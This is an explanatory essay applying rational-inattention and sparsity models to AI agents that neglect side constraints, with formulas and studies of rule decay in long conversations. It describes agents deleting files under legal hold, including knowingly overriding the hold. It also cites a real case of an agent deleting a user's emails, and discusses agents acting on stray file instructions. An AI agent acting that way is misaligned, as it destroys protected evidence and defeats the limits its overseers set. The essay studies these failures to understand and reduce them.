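# Whether AI agents neglect low-salience constraints and safety details as inattention models predict

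## What an AI agent reads and what it can overlook

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run commands on a computer, open and edit files, send messages, or operate a program through its graphical interface, often without a person approving each step. These tasks come with rules that are not part of the goal, such as not contacting customers who have opted out or not making a payment without a second signature. Such a rule is a side constraint, meaning that it limits how the agent may do the task.

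Agents sometimes break a side constraint or overlook a warning in the text they were given. People do this too, and economists have modeled when it happens. Their models assume that attention takes effort, and predict that a decision-maker will ignore information that rarely matters, has low stakes, is hard to process or competes with a lot of other information. In rational inattention, the decision-maker weighs the value of information against the effort of taking it in. Xavier Gabaix's *Behavioral inattention* (2019) sets out the sparsity model, in which minor features of a decision get an attention weight of exactly zero.

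If agents neglect constraints as inattention models predict, a designer could work out in advance which warnings they will miss and make those warnings easier to read or more noticeable. But an agent may also read a rule, restate it correctly and still break it, in which case making the rule more noticeable would change little. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how text reaches an agent.

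### The agent loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's software agent.

A program around the model, called the harness, assembles the prompt, a text that contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words encoded as numbers, and produces new tokens. Its output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again on the whole text. One turn can include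 hundreds of these cycles.

Between calls, the model retains nothing of the task except what the harness puts back into the prompt. Unless training has built a rule into the model, the rule can affect an action only if its text, or some trace of it, is in the prompt when the model chooses that action. The model's context window limits the prompt's length. This window is the largest amount of text the model can process at one time, including its own output. As the history approaches that limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing the earlier history with something shorter, usually a summary.

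### Where a constraint can sit

Each message in the initial prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. In Codex, a developer message near the start describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Instructions from the user's files follow, with the more specific ones later, and the user's request comes last. If the permissions change during the session, Codex appends a new message instead of editing the old one, because an edit would make the model reprocess everything after it. A long session can therefore contain two versions of the same rule.

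Many constraints are in none of these messages. They are somewhere in the environment, and the agent has to come across them.

| Place | Who usually writes it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with developer instructions | The company that builds or deploys the agent | At the first call |
| User instruction | The person handing over the task | When the user sends it |
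| Policy document | Legal, finance or security staff | When the agent opens it, unless the harness loads it at the start |
| File in the workspace | Anyone who has worked there | When the agent opens it, and sometimes only in part |
| Tool result | A program, through an error message or status line | When the agent runs the tool |
| Screen | The designer of a website or application | When the agent captures the screen |

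An agent has the most discretion when deciding which files to open. Anthropic describes a "just in time" approach in which the agent holds only file paths, stored queries and links, and loads the contents when it needs them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can use commands that print only the beginning or end of a file. Agents can use folder names, file sizes and dates to judge what is worth opening. This saves a lot of room in the context window, but it also means that an agent can move or delete a folder knowing only its name and size.

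A constraint may also be split across more than one place. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office tasks, gives the example of a finance procedure that requires two signatures before a payment and a payment tool that shows one is missing. The agent needs both pieces of information to know that it should stop. Each task has a matching version in which the user states the rule in the instruction, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of where the rule appears.

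An agent also should not obey every instruction it comes across. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, study agents that work through a command line, where instructions turn up in README files (the explanatory notes that accompany software), code comments, logs and error reports. Some of these instructions are out of date or concern a different job. In their test tasks, the same file or command output contains both a fact the agent needs and an irrelevant instruction. An agent that acted on both would do things nobody had asked for, and one that ignored both would fail the task. A competent agent therefore has to ignore some of what it reads, but it can go wrong by ignoring the wrong text.

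### A folder under legal hold

In an invented example, a company's shared server is nearly full, and a user asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes. One of the largest folders, `old-mail`, contains former employees' mailboxes, which no one has opened for years. In a short text file in the same folder, `README.txt`, the legal department has written that the files are under legal hold and that nobody may delete or alter them until the department lifts it. A legal hold is an organisation's internal order to preserve records that may serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

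The note is a benign warning, meaning that it is true and no attacker planted it to manipulate the agent. It is a prohibition, which forbids an action, rather than a requirement, which demands one. The user cannot waive it, because someone else has the authority to lift it. Lee and colleagues build their tasks around constraints that the user cannot waive, such as litigation holds on mailboxes.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder. The note can have failed at any of five points.

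1. The agent never opened it. It listed the folders by size, took `old-mail` for disposable and removed it whole.
2. The note was lost from the context. The agent read it, then spent two hours on other folders, and compaction produced a summary that kept the goal and the list of large folders but left out the hold.
3. The note was present but the agent did not notice it. The text was still there, deep inside a long tool result, and played no part in the agent's reasoning or its choice.
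4. The agent noticed the note but gave it little weight. It registered "a README about retention", set this beside the folder's age and size, and put the folder on the deletion list.
5. The agent weighed the note and overrode it. It recognised that the files were under hold and that only the legal department could lift it, then deleted them because no other folder was large enough to meet the target.

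An agent can lose information from its context in several ways. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. A legal hold that the agent read while surveying folders is such a detail. A lighter form of compaction clears old tool results from the history on the assumption that the agent no longer needs them in raw form. This can remove a note that the agent read from a file, because the file's contents are a tool result. Some systems also hand parts of a job to subordinate agents, which return only a condensed summary. A subordinate could read the note and leave it out of its summary, so the main agent would never see it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a scenario in which the compacted history keeps the goal of restoring a service and the means of doing so, but omits the requirement to wait for the release owner's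 approval. In February 2026, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox after a loss of this sort.

The division into five has a precedent in software diagnosis. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent failures partly by what went wrong with information. It separates essential information missing from the model's input, relevant information that the agent overlooked in its history, and departures from instructions. A note that was never opened and a note that compaction removed fall into the same category, since both were missing from the input. They need to be separated here because an agent that leaves a file unopened has made a choice about what to read. The paper also has a category for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. For example, an agent might decide to keep `old-mail` and then issue a deletion command whose pattern matches it.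 This slip falls outside the five points because the agent had already taken the note into account when it made its decision.

### Telling the failures apart

All five cases end with the folder deleted, but the record of the run helps narrow down which one occurred. Searching the tool results shows whether the text of the note ever appeared, and checking the prompt at the moment of deletion shows whether it was still there. Lee and colleagues use a program to check whether the last line of the relevant rule was displayed to the agent, and a second language model to judge from a sample of transcripts whether the agent wrote the rule down before acting. Mavali and colleagues attach a unique string of characters to each planted instruction and search the agent's terminal output for it.

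Display is the easy part. Gabaix draws a distinction, for people, between observable attention, the time *T* that someone spends on information, and effective attention *m*, the extent to which the information enters the decision. A bored student can sit through an eighty-minute lecture and learn almost nothing. He links the two through mental effort *M*, with the illustrative formula

*m* = 1 − e^(−α*MT*),

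where α is a positive constant. If effort is zero then *m* is zero, however large *T* becomes. With more effort or more time *m* rises towards 1, which stands for full use of the information. The presence of a note in an agent's context window is closer to *T* than to *m*: it makes use possible and does not establish it.

Effort is hard to observe in people, but an agent's written reasoning gives a partial view of it. The view is partial because a model may restate a rule and then act as if it were absent, or be influenced by a note that its reasoning never mentions. A transcript that omits a note is therefore only weak evidence that the agent missed it. An experimenter can test the note's effect by running the same task many times with and without it. If the agent deletes the folder equally often in both conditions, the note has had no effect on the deletion rate. But the agent may have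 missed the note, or read it and consistently overridden it, so the experimenter needs both the comparison and the transcript.

### Which failures count as inattention

*The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) defines attention as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource to some information-processing tasks to the exclusion of others. The definition also requires that the decision-maker could potentially control where the resource goes. The paper describes human attention as a cascade of constraints at different levels of processing. An AI agent's path from reading a file to taking an action at least resembles that cascade.

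On this definition, leaving the note unopened can be inattention, because opening it would have used a tool call and some space in the context window. Failing to notice a note that is in the context is the clearest case. Loss through compaction is harder to classify. If the harness clears old tool results by a fixed rule, the agent had no control over the outcome and the condition is not met. If a model writes the summary and selects what to keep under a length limit, it makes something like a choice about scarce capacity, though at an earlier step than the deletion.

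An agent that notices the note but gives it little weight may or may not be inattentive. It would fit Gabaix's framework, in which an attention weight between 0 and 1 means that a decision-maker reacts only partly to a fact. But it may also have attended fully to the note and judged, rightly or wrongly, that the hold was probably out of date. Overriding the note after weighing it is a matter of priorities or obedience, not inattention.

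Research on people faces the same difficulty. In *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, Handel and Schwartzstein (2018) attribute consumers' failure to use available information partly to frictions, such as search costs and rational inattention, and partly to "mental gaps", such as mistaken beliefs about how the world works. They criticize most highly cited papers for assuming that one mechanism is at work and the others are not. An agent that believes old mail is always disposable has a mental gap in this sense, and making the note easier to access might not correct that belief.

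"Attention" has a separate technical meaning inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. There it is an operation that gives each earlier token a weight by putting learned similarity scores through a formula called the softmax. Nguyen and Zhu (2026) point out in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* that the optimal choice rule in rational inattention has the same mathematical form. But the transformer's scores are similarities between tokens, while the scores in rational inattention are payoffs from actions, so a large transformer weight on the words "legal hold" does not show that the hold affected the agent's decision.

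### Salience and stakes

Salience is how much a piece of information stands out because of its position, wording or contrast, regardless of its importance. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) lists contrast with the surroundings, surprise and prominence as the main sources of salience in human perception. Salient things draw attention automatically and can draw it away from what matters for the decision. In rational inattention and the sparsity model, a decision-maker instead directs attention according to goals and expectations.

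The stakes of a piece of information are how much worse the outcome is if someone ignores it. The note in `old-mail` has high stakes but low salience, since it is one small file with an ordinary name among thousands. A message in capitals announcing a new version of the disk-cleaning program would have low stakes and high salience. Renaming the note `DO-NOT-DELETE.txt` would raise its salience without changing the stakes. If an experiment puts the serious warnings in capitals and the trivial ones in small print, stakes and salience change together, and researchers cannot tell which one caused the result.

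It is less clear whose stakes matter when an AI agent deletes files than when a shopper compares prices. The user wants disk space and may get into trouble over the deletion. The company could face penalties in court, and the opposing party in the lawsuit could lose its evidence. The model faces no such penalties, and its behaviour was shaped by training that rewarded some outcomes and not others. If training rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalised the destruction of protected files, then heeding a note of great importance to the legal department would have added almost nothing to the model's reward.

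Economic models of inattention use the decision-maker's own payoff. An agent that neglects the hold could contradict these models if its payoff is the company's, or support them if its payoff is the training reward. An experimenter who chose between these payoffs after seeing the result could make the models fit any behaviour. To test the models, the experimenter has to say beforehand whose losses count, then vary those losses while keeping the wording and position of the warning fixed.

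## What rational inattention and sparsity models predict

Christopher Sims set out rational inattention in 2003. The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that in this theory, people can ask any question and choose how accurate an answer they want. In many other economic theories of information, they only decide whether to buy information of a given kind, such as a survey with a known margin of error.

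Sims measured information by entropy, a measure of uncertainty from communication theory. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty, while learning whether a hazard with a 1% probability is real removes only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always the expected one. Sims's decision-maker could process only a fixed amount of mutual information, which is this average reduction in uncertainty.

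### A price for information

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), put a price on information instead of a fixed limit. Their decision-maker first decides what to find out about the facts that determine the payoffs, and then takes the action that looks best. The aim is to maximise

expected payoff − λ × mutual information,

where λ is the price of one unit of information. Finding out something that would not change the action is a waste, so the amount of information can be read off from how closely the action follows the facts. If the same action results whatever the facts are, the decision-maker has learned nothing and paid nothing.

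At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. This means that *v*ᵢ − λ log(*P*(*i* | *v*)/*P*(*i*)) has the same value for every action *i* in use. Here *v*ᵢ is the true payoff of the action, *P*(*i* | *v*) is the probability of choosing it when the payoffs are *v*, and *P*(*i*) is its average probability over all the situations that might arise. Solving for the choice probability gives

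*P*(*i* | *v*) = *P*(*i*) e^(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *P*(*j*) e^(*v*ⱼ/λ).

Economists call this a logit rule. The average probabilities *P*(*i*) reflect the decision-maker's prior beliefs, so an action that looked good beforehand is more likely to be chosen, even when its true payoff is low. When information is free, the decision-maker always picks the best action. As λ rises, choices depend less on the facts and more on prior beliefs.

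Only the ratio of payoffs to λ enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, the penalty per unit of information. Either change leads the decision-maker to learn more and make fewer mistakes.

### A warning that rarely applies

Suppose an AI agent is about to take an action, and a nearby warning describes a hazard that is real with probability *p*. If the agent stops, it loses *c* whether or not the hazard is real. If it goes ahead, it loses *L* if the hazard is real and nothing otherwise, with *L* larger than *c*.

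Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) worked out when a rationally inattentive decision-maker never chooses an option. Their condition, as Maćkowiak and colleagues give it, uses a ratio calculated for each possible state of the facts. The numerator is e^(payoff/λ) for the option, and the denominator is the average of e^(payoff/λ) over the options in use, weighted by how often the decision-maker uses them. If the expected value of this ratio is at most 1, the decision-maker never chooses the option.

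To apply it, suppose the agent always goes ahead. Going ahead contributes 1 when there is no hazard and e^(−*L*/λ) when there is one. Stopping contributes e^(−*c*/λ) in both cases. The agent never stops if

(1 − *p*) e^(−*c*/λ) + *p* e^((*L*−*c*)/λ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by e^(*c*/λ) gives 1 − *p* + *p* e^(*L*/λ) ≤ e^(*c*/λ), and so

*p* ≤ (e^(*c*/λ) − 1) / (e^(*L*/λ) − 1).

At or below this threshold the agent never checks, because nothing it could learn is worth the attention it would take. The table shows the result for *c* = 1 and λ = 2. It also shows the threshold for an agent that cannot check, which goes ahead whenever *pL* is at most *c*. The last column applies the logit rule to a hazard that is real 2% of the time.

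| Loss *L* | Never checks if *p* is at or below | Threshold if checking is impossible | Real hazards missed when *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 25% | All |
| 10 | 0.44% | 10% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 5% | 0.1% |

Raising the loss fivefold, from 4 to 20, shrinks the range of hazard probabilities that the agent ignores by a factor of more than 3,000. Once *L* is several times λ, each time the loss rises by another λ, the threshold below which the agent ignores the hazard falls by a factor of about 2.7. At intermediate probabilities, the agent checks but makes some mistakes. With a loss of 10 and a 2% chance of a hazard, it stops in 79% of the cases where the hazard is real and in 2.5% of those where it is not. Above a hazard probability of about 40%, the agent always stops without checking.

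The threshold falls steeply because the model's cost of information depends on how much uncertainty a check removes, and checking for a very rare hazard removes little on average. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on this cost function. For an AI agent, opening a file uses about the same number of tokens however likely the hazard is. If one look has a fixed cost *k* and shows for certain whether the hazard is present, looking is better than going ahead without looking when *p*(*L* − *c*) is greater than *k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the thresholds for losses of 4, 10 and 20 are 3.3%, 1.1% and 0.5%. The same fivefold rise in the loss now shrinks the ignored region only about sixfold. Higher stakes reduce neglect under either kind of cost, so an experiment can test the direction of the effect, but not its size, without knowing which kind applies.

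### A fixed budget

In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) use Sims's fixed limit to study how people divide their attention between preparing for normal times and preparing for a rare event. One of their examples is the Fukushima nuclear accident, where staff opened the emergency manual after the power failed and found no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity.

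In the model, people can process *K* bits in total. The value of thinking about an event depends on its weight, which is the product of its probability, the loss from a mistake if it happens, and the initial uncertainty about what to do. People do not think about the rare event at all if its weight is at most 2^(−2*K*) times that of normal times. With *K* = 2, this cutoff is 1/16. An event with odds of 1 to 1,000 then gets no attention unless the loss from a mistake is more than about 62 times as large as in normal times, assuming equal uncertainty about both.

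Above the cutoff, people divide their attention so that expected losses, weighted by probability, are equal across events. If the odds of a rare event are 1 to 1,000, the expected loss when it happens is 1,000 times the expected loss in normal times. This holds even if mistakes in the rare event do more harm, because people then give the event only enough extra attention to make the weighted losses equal again. Good decisions in ordinary cases are therefore poor evidence of good decisions in rare ones.

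Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also let people learn how likely the event is. In their example, people start with an estimate of 1%. After 100 periods without the event, the estimate has halved to 0.5% and attention has fallen too. If the event then occurs, the estimate returns to about 1% and attention jumps.

Another result is that people prepare even less for a rare event when limited liability caps their losses equally in rare and normal times. This is because their mistakes are largest in the rare event and the cap applies most often then. Something similar could happen in training an AI agent. If training scores every failed run as zero, a run that destroys irreplaceable records gets the same score as one that leaves a report unfinished.

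Models with a fixed attention budget and models with a penalty per unit of attention predict different results when all stakes rise together. Making every loss ten times larger does not change attention under a fixed budget, since the relative weights stay the same. Under a per-unit penalty, it increases attention to everything. Telling an agent that the whole job is extremely important therefore tests something different from raising the stakes of a single rule.

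### The sparsity rule

Gabaix's sparsity model, the subject of Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone who simplifies the world before choosing, keeping only the variables of first-order importance. In a simple version of the model, giving an attention weight *m* to a feature of importance Λ causes a loss of ½Λ(1 − *m*)², and attention itself costs κ*m*. The total is smallest where Λ(1 − *m*) = κ. When Λ is below κ this would give a negative weight, so the weight is zero:

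*m* = max(0, 1 − κ/Λ).

With κ = 1, features of importance 0.5, 2 and 10 get weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The decision-maker ignores the first and gives the other two only partial attention.

When a feature's weight is below 1, the decision-maker partly replaces its true value with a default. Gabaix (2014), in *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"*, writes that the default typically sets variables to their expected value until a detailed analysis is possible. Suppose a restriction applies to 1% of folders, and a note shows that it applies to this one. At a weight of 0.5, the decision-maker acts as if the chance were 50.5%, halfway between the default and the truth. At a weight of zero, the decision-maker ignores the note and acts as if the chance were still 1%.

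Importance rises with how much the feature varies, how strongly it should change the action, and how harmful a wrong action is. For a hazard that is either present or absent, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to *p* when the hazard is rare. If *S* stands for everything else that makes the hazard important, its importance is Λ = *p*(1 − *p*)*S*. With κ = 1, the decision-maker ignores hazards with a probability below about 11% when *S* is 10, 1% when it is 100, and 0.1% when it is 1,000. This cutoff falls roughly in inverse proportion to the stakes, as it does with a fixed cost per look, and far more slowly than in Matějka and McKay's model.

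### Five predictions for AI agents

To test these models on AI agents, an experimenter must first decide whose losses count and what to treat as the cost of attention, which could be extra tool calls, extra reasoning, or some limit inside the neural network. Given those choices, the models yield five predictions.

1. **Stakes.** If a warning's wording, position and probability stay the same, neglect falls as the loss from ignoring it rises. The agent has to know the stakes from somewhere other than the warning, such as the task description, because the models set attention by what the decision-maker expects to find. If the size of the loss appears only in the last line of the warning, an agent that skipped the warning cannot respond to it.

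2. **Rarity.** Among warnings with the same potential loss, agents neglect those that seldom apply more than those that often do. Below some frequency, neglect is complete. What matters is how often such warnings applied in the agent's training or earlier in the same run, so a series of irrelevant notices should increase neglect and a real incident should reduce it.

3. **Processing cost.** Neglect rises when a warning takes more effort to find or understand. For *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, the frequency below which the agent never checks is 0.008% at λ = 1, 0.44% at λ = 2 and 3.5% at λ = 5. A warning in a separate file, or in dense legal language, should therefore lose more readers than a plain sentence in the instructions. The effect should be weakest for warnings with very high stakes, which are worth reading at almost any price.

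4. **Competing information.** Neglect rises as other matters compete for attention, and minor rules suffer first. This follows from a fixed budget. If each unit of information has a constant price, unrelated warnings do not affect one another, and the same is true of the simple sparsity rule.

5. **Errors that look like missing knowledge.** An agent that pays no attention to a warning behaves as it would if the warning were absent. With partial attention, its behaviour lies somewhere between that and full compliance. An inattentive agent may also appear to obey a rule that happens to match its usual behaviour, so only rules that require something unusual can reveal the neglect.

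The fourth prediction can be made more exact by extending Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's calculation to more than two matters. Suppose ten rules share a budget of 10 bits, and one rule has 256 times the weight of each of the others. The best division gives that rule 4.6 bits and each of the others 0.6. This leaves 0.2% of the initial variance for the important rule and 44% for each ordinary one. Adding forty more ordinary rules raises these figures to 0.3% and 85%, so the agent almost stops attending to the ordinary rules while the important one is hardly affected.

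Extra material can also lead an agent to notice something it would otherwise have ignored. Matějka and McKay give an example in which adding a third option makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. At first the decision-maker has no reason to investigate and always takes a safe action. The new option brings a large payoff or a large loss depending on the facts, so investigating becomes worthwhile. The decision-maker then sometimes discovers that an option it had ignored is the best. Similarly, an agent that has to open a file for another reason may heed a warning that was not worth looking for on its own.

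### Three rival explanations

Agents could neglect constraints without weighing the value of information against the effort of processing it. If salience drives attention, as in the theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, moving a notice to the top of a page or putting it in capitals should change behaviour even if the notice is trivial. A rare warning could also stand out because it is surprising, contrary to the second prediction.

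Comparing formats alone cannot separate the two theories, because capitals also make a warning easier to find and so reduce the effort needed to process it. An experimenter would have to vary format and stakes independently. If an agent knows the stakes of two notices and can read both with little effort, but regularly gives more attention to a trivial one in capitals than to a grave one in ordinary type, that favours salience.

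Another possibility is a fixed processing limit. The model may use information less reliably when the text is long or the information is poorly positioned, regardless of how much depends on it. This differs from Sims's fixed budget, which the decision-maker can direct towards important matters. The standard formula for transformer attention, which Nguyen and Zhu set out, shows one way length could have this effect. The weights that an attention head (one of many parallel units that compare tokens) gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1. Suppose one token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other. In a text of 1,000 tokens it gets about half of the total weight, but in a text of 100,000 tokens it gets about 1%. More text can therefore dilute attention without any judgement about what is important, though this does not establish that long texts cause neglect, because a real model has many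 heads and layers and can learn sharper scores.

The remaining rival explanation is deliberate override, in which the agent knowingly breaks the rule. This is hard to distinguish from inattention by actions alone. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) points out that standard choice data conflate utilities and perceptions. Under the threshold formula, for example, an agent with *c* = 1, *L* = 10 and λ = 5 ignores hazards with a probability below 3.5%, and so does an agent with *c* = 0.4, *L* = 4 and λ = 2. The two act identically, even though the first has a higher information cost and the second cares less about the outcome.

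Kristensen and Zhu (2026) show in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* that, with enough observed variation, researchers can recover important parts of a decision-maker's payoffs and information costs from choices, even without knowing the decision-maker's prior beliefs. But choices carry very little information about these quantities when the decision-maker never picks some of the options. An experiment in which an agent breaks a rule in every run would therefore reveal little about why it does so. It would be more useful to test a rule that the agent breaks only some of the time.

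The table compares what each explanation predicts when an experimenter makes one change and holds the rest of the task fixed.

| Change | Costly attention | Salience | Fixed processing limit | Deliberate override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes of one rule | Fewer violations | No change | No change | Fewer violations if the agent cares about the loss |
| Make the warning apply less often | More violations | Possibly fewer, through surprise | No change | No change if the agent knows that it applies now |
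| Make the warning more prominent | Fewer violations if it becomes easier to find | Fewer violations | No change if length and position stay the same | No change |
| Add unrelated text | Minor rules suffer first, under a fixed budget | Depends on how prominent the new text is | Rules suffer regardless of stakes | No change |
| Have the agent state the rule just before acting | Far fewer violations | Far fewer violations | Far fewer violations | Violations continue |

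An agent that breaks fewer rules when the stakes are higher may pay more attention then, but it may also break rules knowingly and hold back when the potential loss is large. The test in the last row separates these two explanations better, though imperfectly, because asking an agent to state a rule also signals that someone considers the rule important. That could change the agent's priorities as well as its attention.

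### Comparisons with language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) apply rational inattention directly to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*. They call self-attention, the transformer's method of weighting tokens, "a special type of rational inattention mechanism". They also had an agent based on Meta's Llama model sort texts into six levels of hate speech, and collected 200 pairs of true and assigned labels. They then applied a revealed-preference test, which checks whether any set of payoffs and information costs could make the observed choices optimal, and concluded that such agents act as rationally inattentive decision-makers.

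Passing this test is weak evidence about neglected warnings. Trivial payoffs can satisfy its conditions. For example, no choice is a mistake if every action is worth the same. Jain and Krishnamurthy therefore select the payoffs that pass by the widest margin. In their results, the agent appears to gain most from correctly labelling the most toxic texts. The agent may treat those texts as more important, but they may also be the easiest to recognise. Jain and Krishnamurthy infer the payoffs by fitting the agent's behaviour, whereas testing the first prediction requires an experimenter to set the stakes and observe whether behaviour changes.

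Nguyen and Zhu prove that a transformer's attention weights maximise the average similarity score plus a constant times the entropy of the weights, and they treat this as a problem of the rational-inattention type. The entropy term rewards spreading weight over many tokens. The corresponding term in rational inattention penalises making actions depend on uncertain facts, averaged over everything the decision-maker thinks might be true. The attention formula includes no such beliefs, and it has no counterpart to the average choice probabilities that favour familiar actions in rational inattention.

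The shared formula can also be derived without assuming any decision about what is worth knowing. Matějka and McKay list several such derivations. In one, people know their options, but their valuations contain a certain kind of random noise. In another, people make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out their choices. In physics, the same form gives the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how molecules in a gas spread over energy levels.

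The two formulas also differ in how they could respond to stakes. In rational inattention, raising the stakes works like lowering λ, and choices become more accurate. The corresponding constant in a transformer is the square root of the number of dimensions in the vectors that an attention head compares. Designers fix this number before training, so it is the same for a warning about lost evidence as for a note about file names. A model could still learn during training to give higher scores to words that signal serious losses, but the formula does not require it.

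## How rules weaken as instructions grow longer and more numerous

A model that reliably finds a fact in a long text can still fail to follow a list of simple rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on both tasks. The models correctly answered at least 98% of questions about single facts, even with up to 64,000 tokens of invented encyclopedia entries in context. When they had to write a short essay under 80 rules at once, almost no essay followed every rule. Following a rule means applying it everywhere it is relevant in the output, whereas answering a question about a fact takes only one successful search.

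Inattention models and models with a fixed processing limit both predict that compliance falls as the text gets longer and the rules more numerous. They differ on whether the agent gives up minor rules first, as it would if it divided limited attention sensibly.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, April 2026) reported that prohibitions weaken over a conversation but requirements do not. Each run simulated a debugging session for a web application. In the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required a status label at the start of every response, the incident number, and an audit tag at the end. The other five prohibited bullet points, markdown headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

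After more investigation, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. The request came at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, usually with 30 runs per model at each of these turns. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers, but recorded results for each rule on only four of them. The table gives the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25, in runs without added text.

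| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with status label | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No markdown headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
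| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. At turn 5, 73% of its reports obeyed the ban on bullet points, but only a third did by turn 16 and a fifth by turn 25. Every report still included the incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed no such asymmetry. It broke a rule in only two of 363 runs, and Gamage could not establish why it was so reliable.

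These results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, with a smaller part from the ban on code blocks in one model. The models kept obeying most other prohibitions, and they failed to follow some requirements. Averaged over all depths in these runs, Qwen obeyed the prohibitions 85% of the time and the requirements 79% of the time, while Nemotron obeyed them 91% and 84% of the time. Because every run included the policy file, the study cannot show how often a model would have avoided "however" without being told to.

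### Why a requirement can hold while a prohibition fails

All eight rules came from one file that the agent read in the second turn. They were equally far back in its context when it wrote its report, so distance alone cannot explain why it followed some rules and not others.

Part of the explanation may be the agent's own earlier output. Each response that contains the incident number becomes part of the prompt for the next one. By turn 25, the history holds many examples of the number, the latest only one turn old, and the model can copy the pattern without using the policy file. Obeying a ban on bulleted lists adds no example to copy, and if the model breaks the ban, it may imitate that list in later responses.

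The same asymmetry makes the failure easy to miss. At turn 13, all of Mistral's reports included the incident number and 63% contained bullet points. Someone checking only for the number would have concluded the agent was still following the policy.

Gamage accepts that copying may contribute but thinks the main cause is dilution: the growing history draws the model's attention away from the policy. One argument is that copying should have kept requirements stable from the start, and in Nemotron it did not. But a model that copies its earlier reports would also repeat their omissions, and Qwen met the audit-tag requirement in only 47% of reports at turn 5. Replacing the agent's earlier responses with perfectly compliant ones would separate the two causes, but Gamage leaves this test to future work.

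Single prompts, where the model has no earlier output to copy, produced the opposite pattern. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule together with extra work, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. The models almost always obeyed bans on commas and on particular words. They most often failed requirements for the end of the response, and DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points. Mittal suggests that this is because a ban applies to every token the model writes, while a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens of other material. The individual figures are rough because each type of rule had only six test prompts. The reversal is still evidence that prohibitions are not weaker in general, and it fits the idea that models keep following visible requirements by copying their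 earlier responses.

Mittal also found that an explicit heading and a closing reminder raised compliance to 90–100%. This is evidence against deliberate override, since a reminder should have little effect on a deliberate choice to break the rule. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the prompts with reminders left out the original writing task, so they asked for less work.

Gamage tested whether competing text weakens a rule by adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. At turn 5, this cut Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. By turn 25, compliance was 20% with or without the descriptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations. These accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini and none in Llama. Text that looks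 relevant to the job may therefore weaken a rule more than filler does, although Gamage did not repeat this comparison on the models with rule-by-rule results.

Models also follow a rule less reliably as the conversation moves on from it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using rules from real users, such as a ban on pronouns. With one rule given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given together and by 63% when the three were given one after another. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, but then fell faster than it had at the start.

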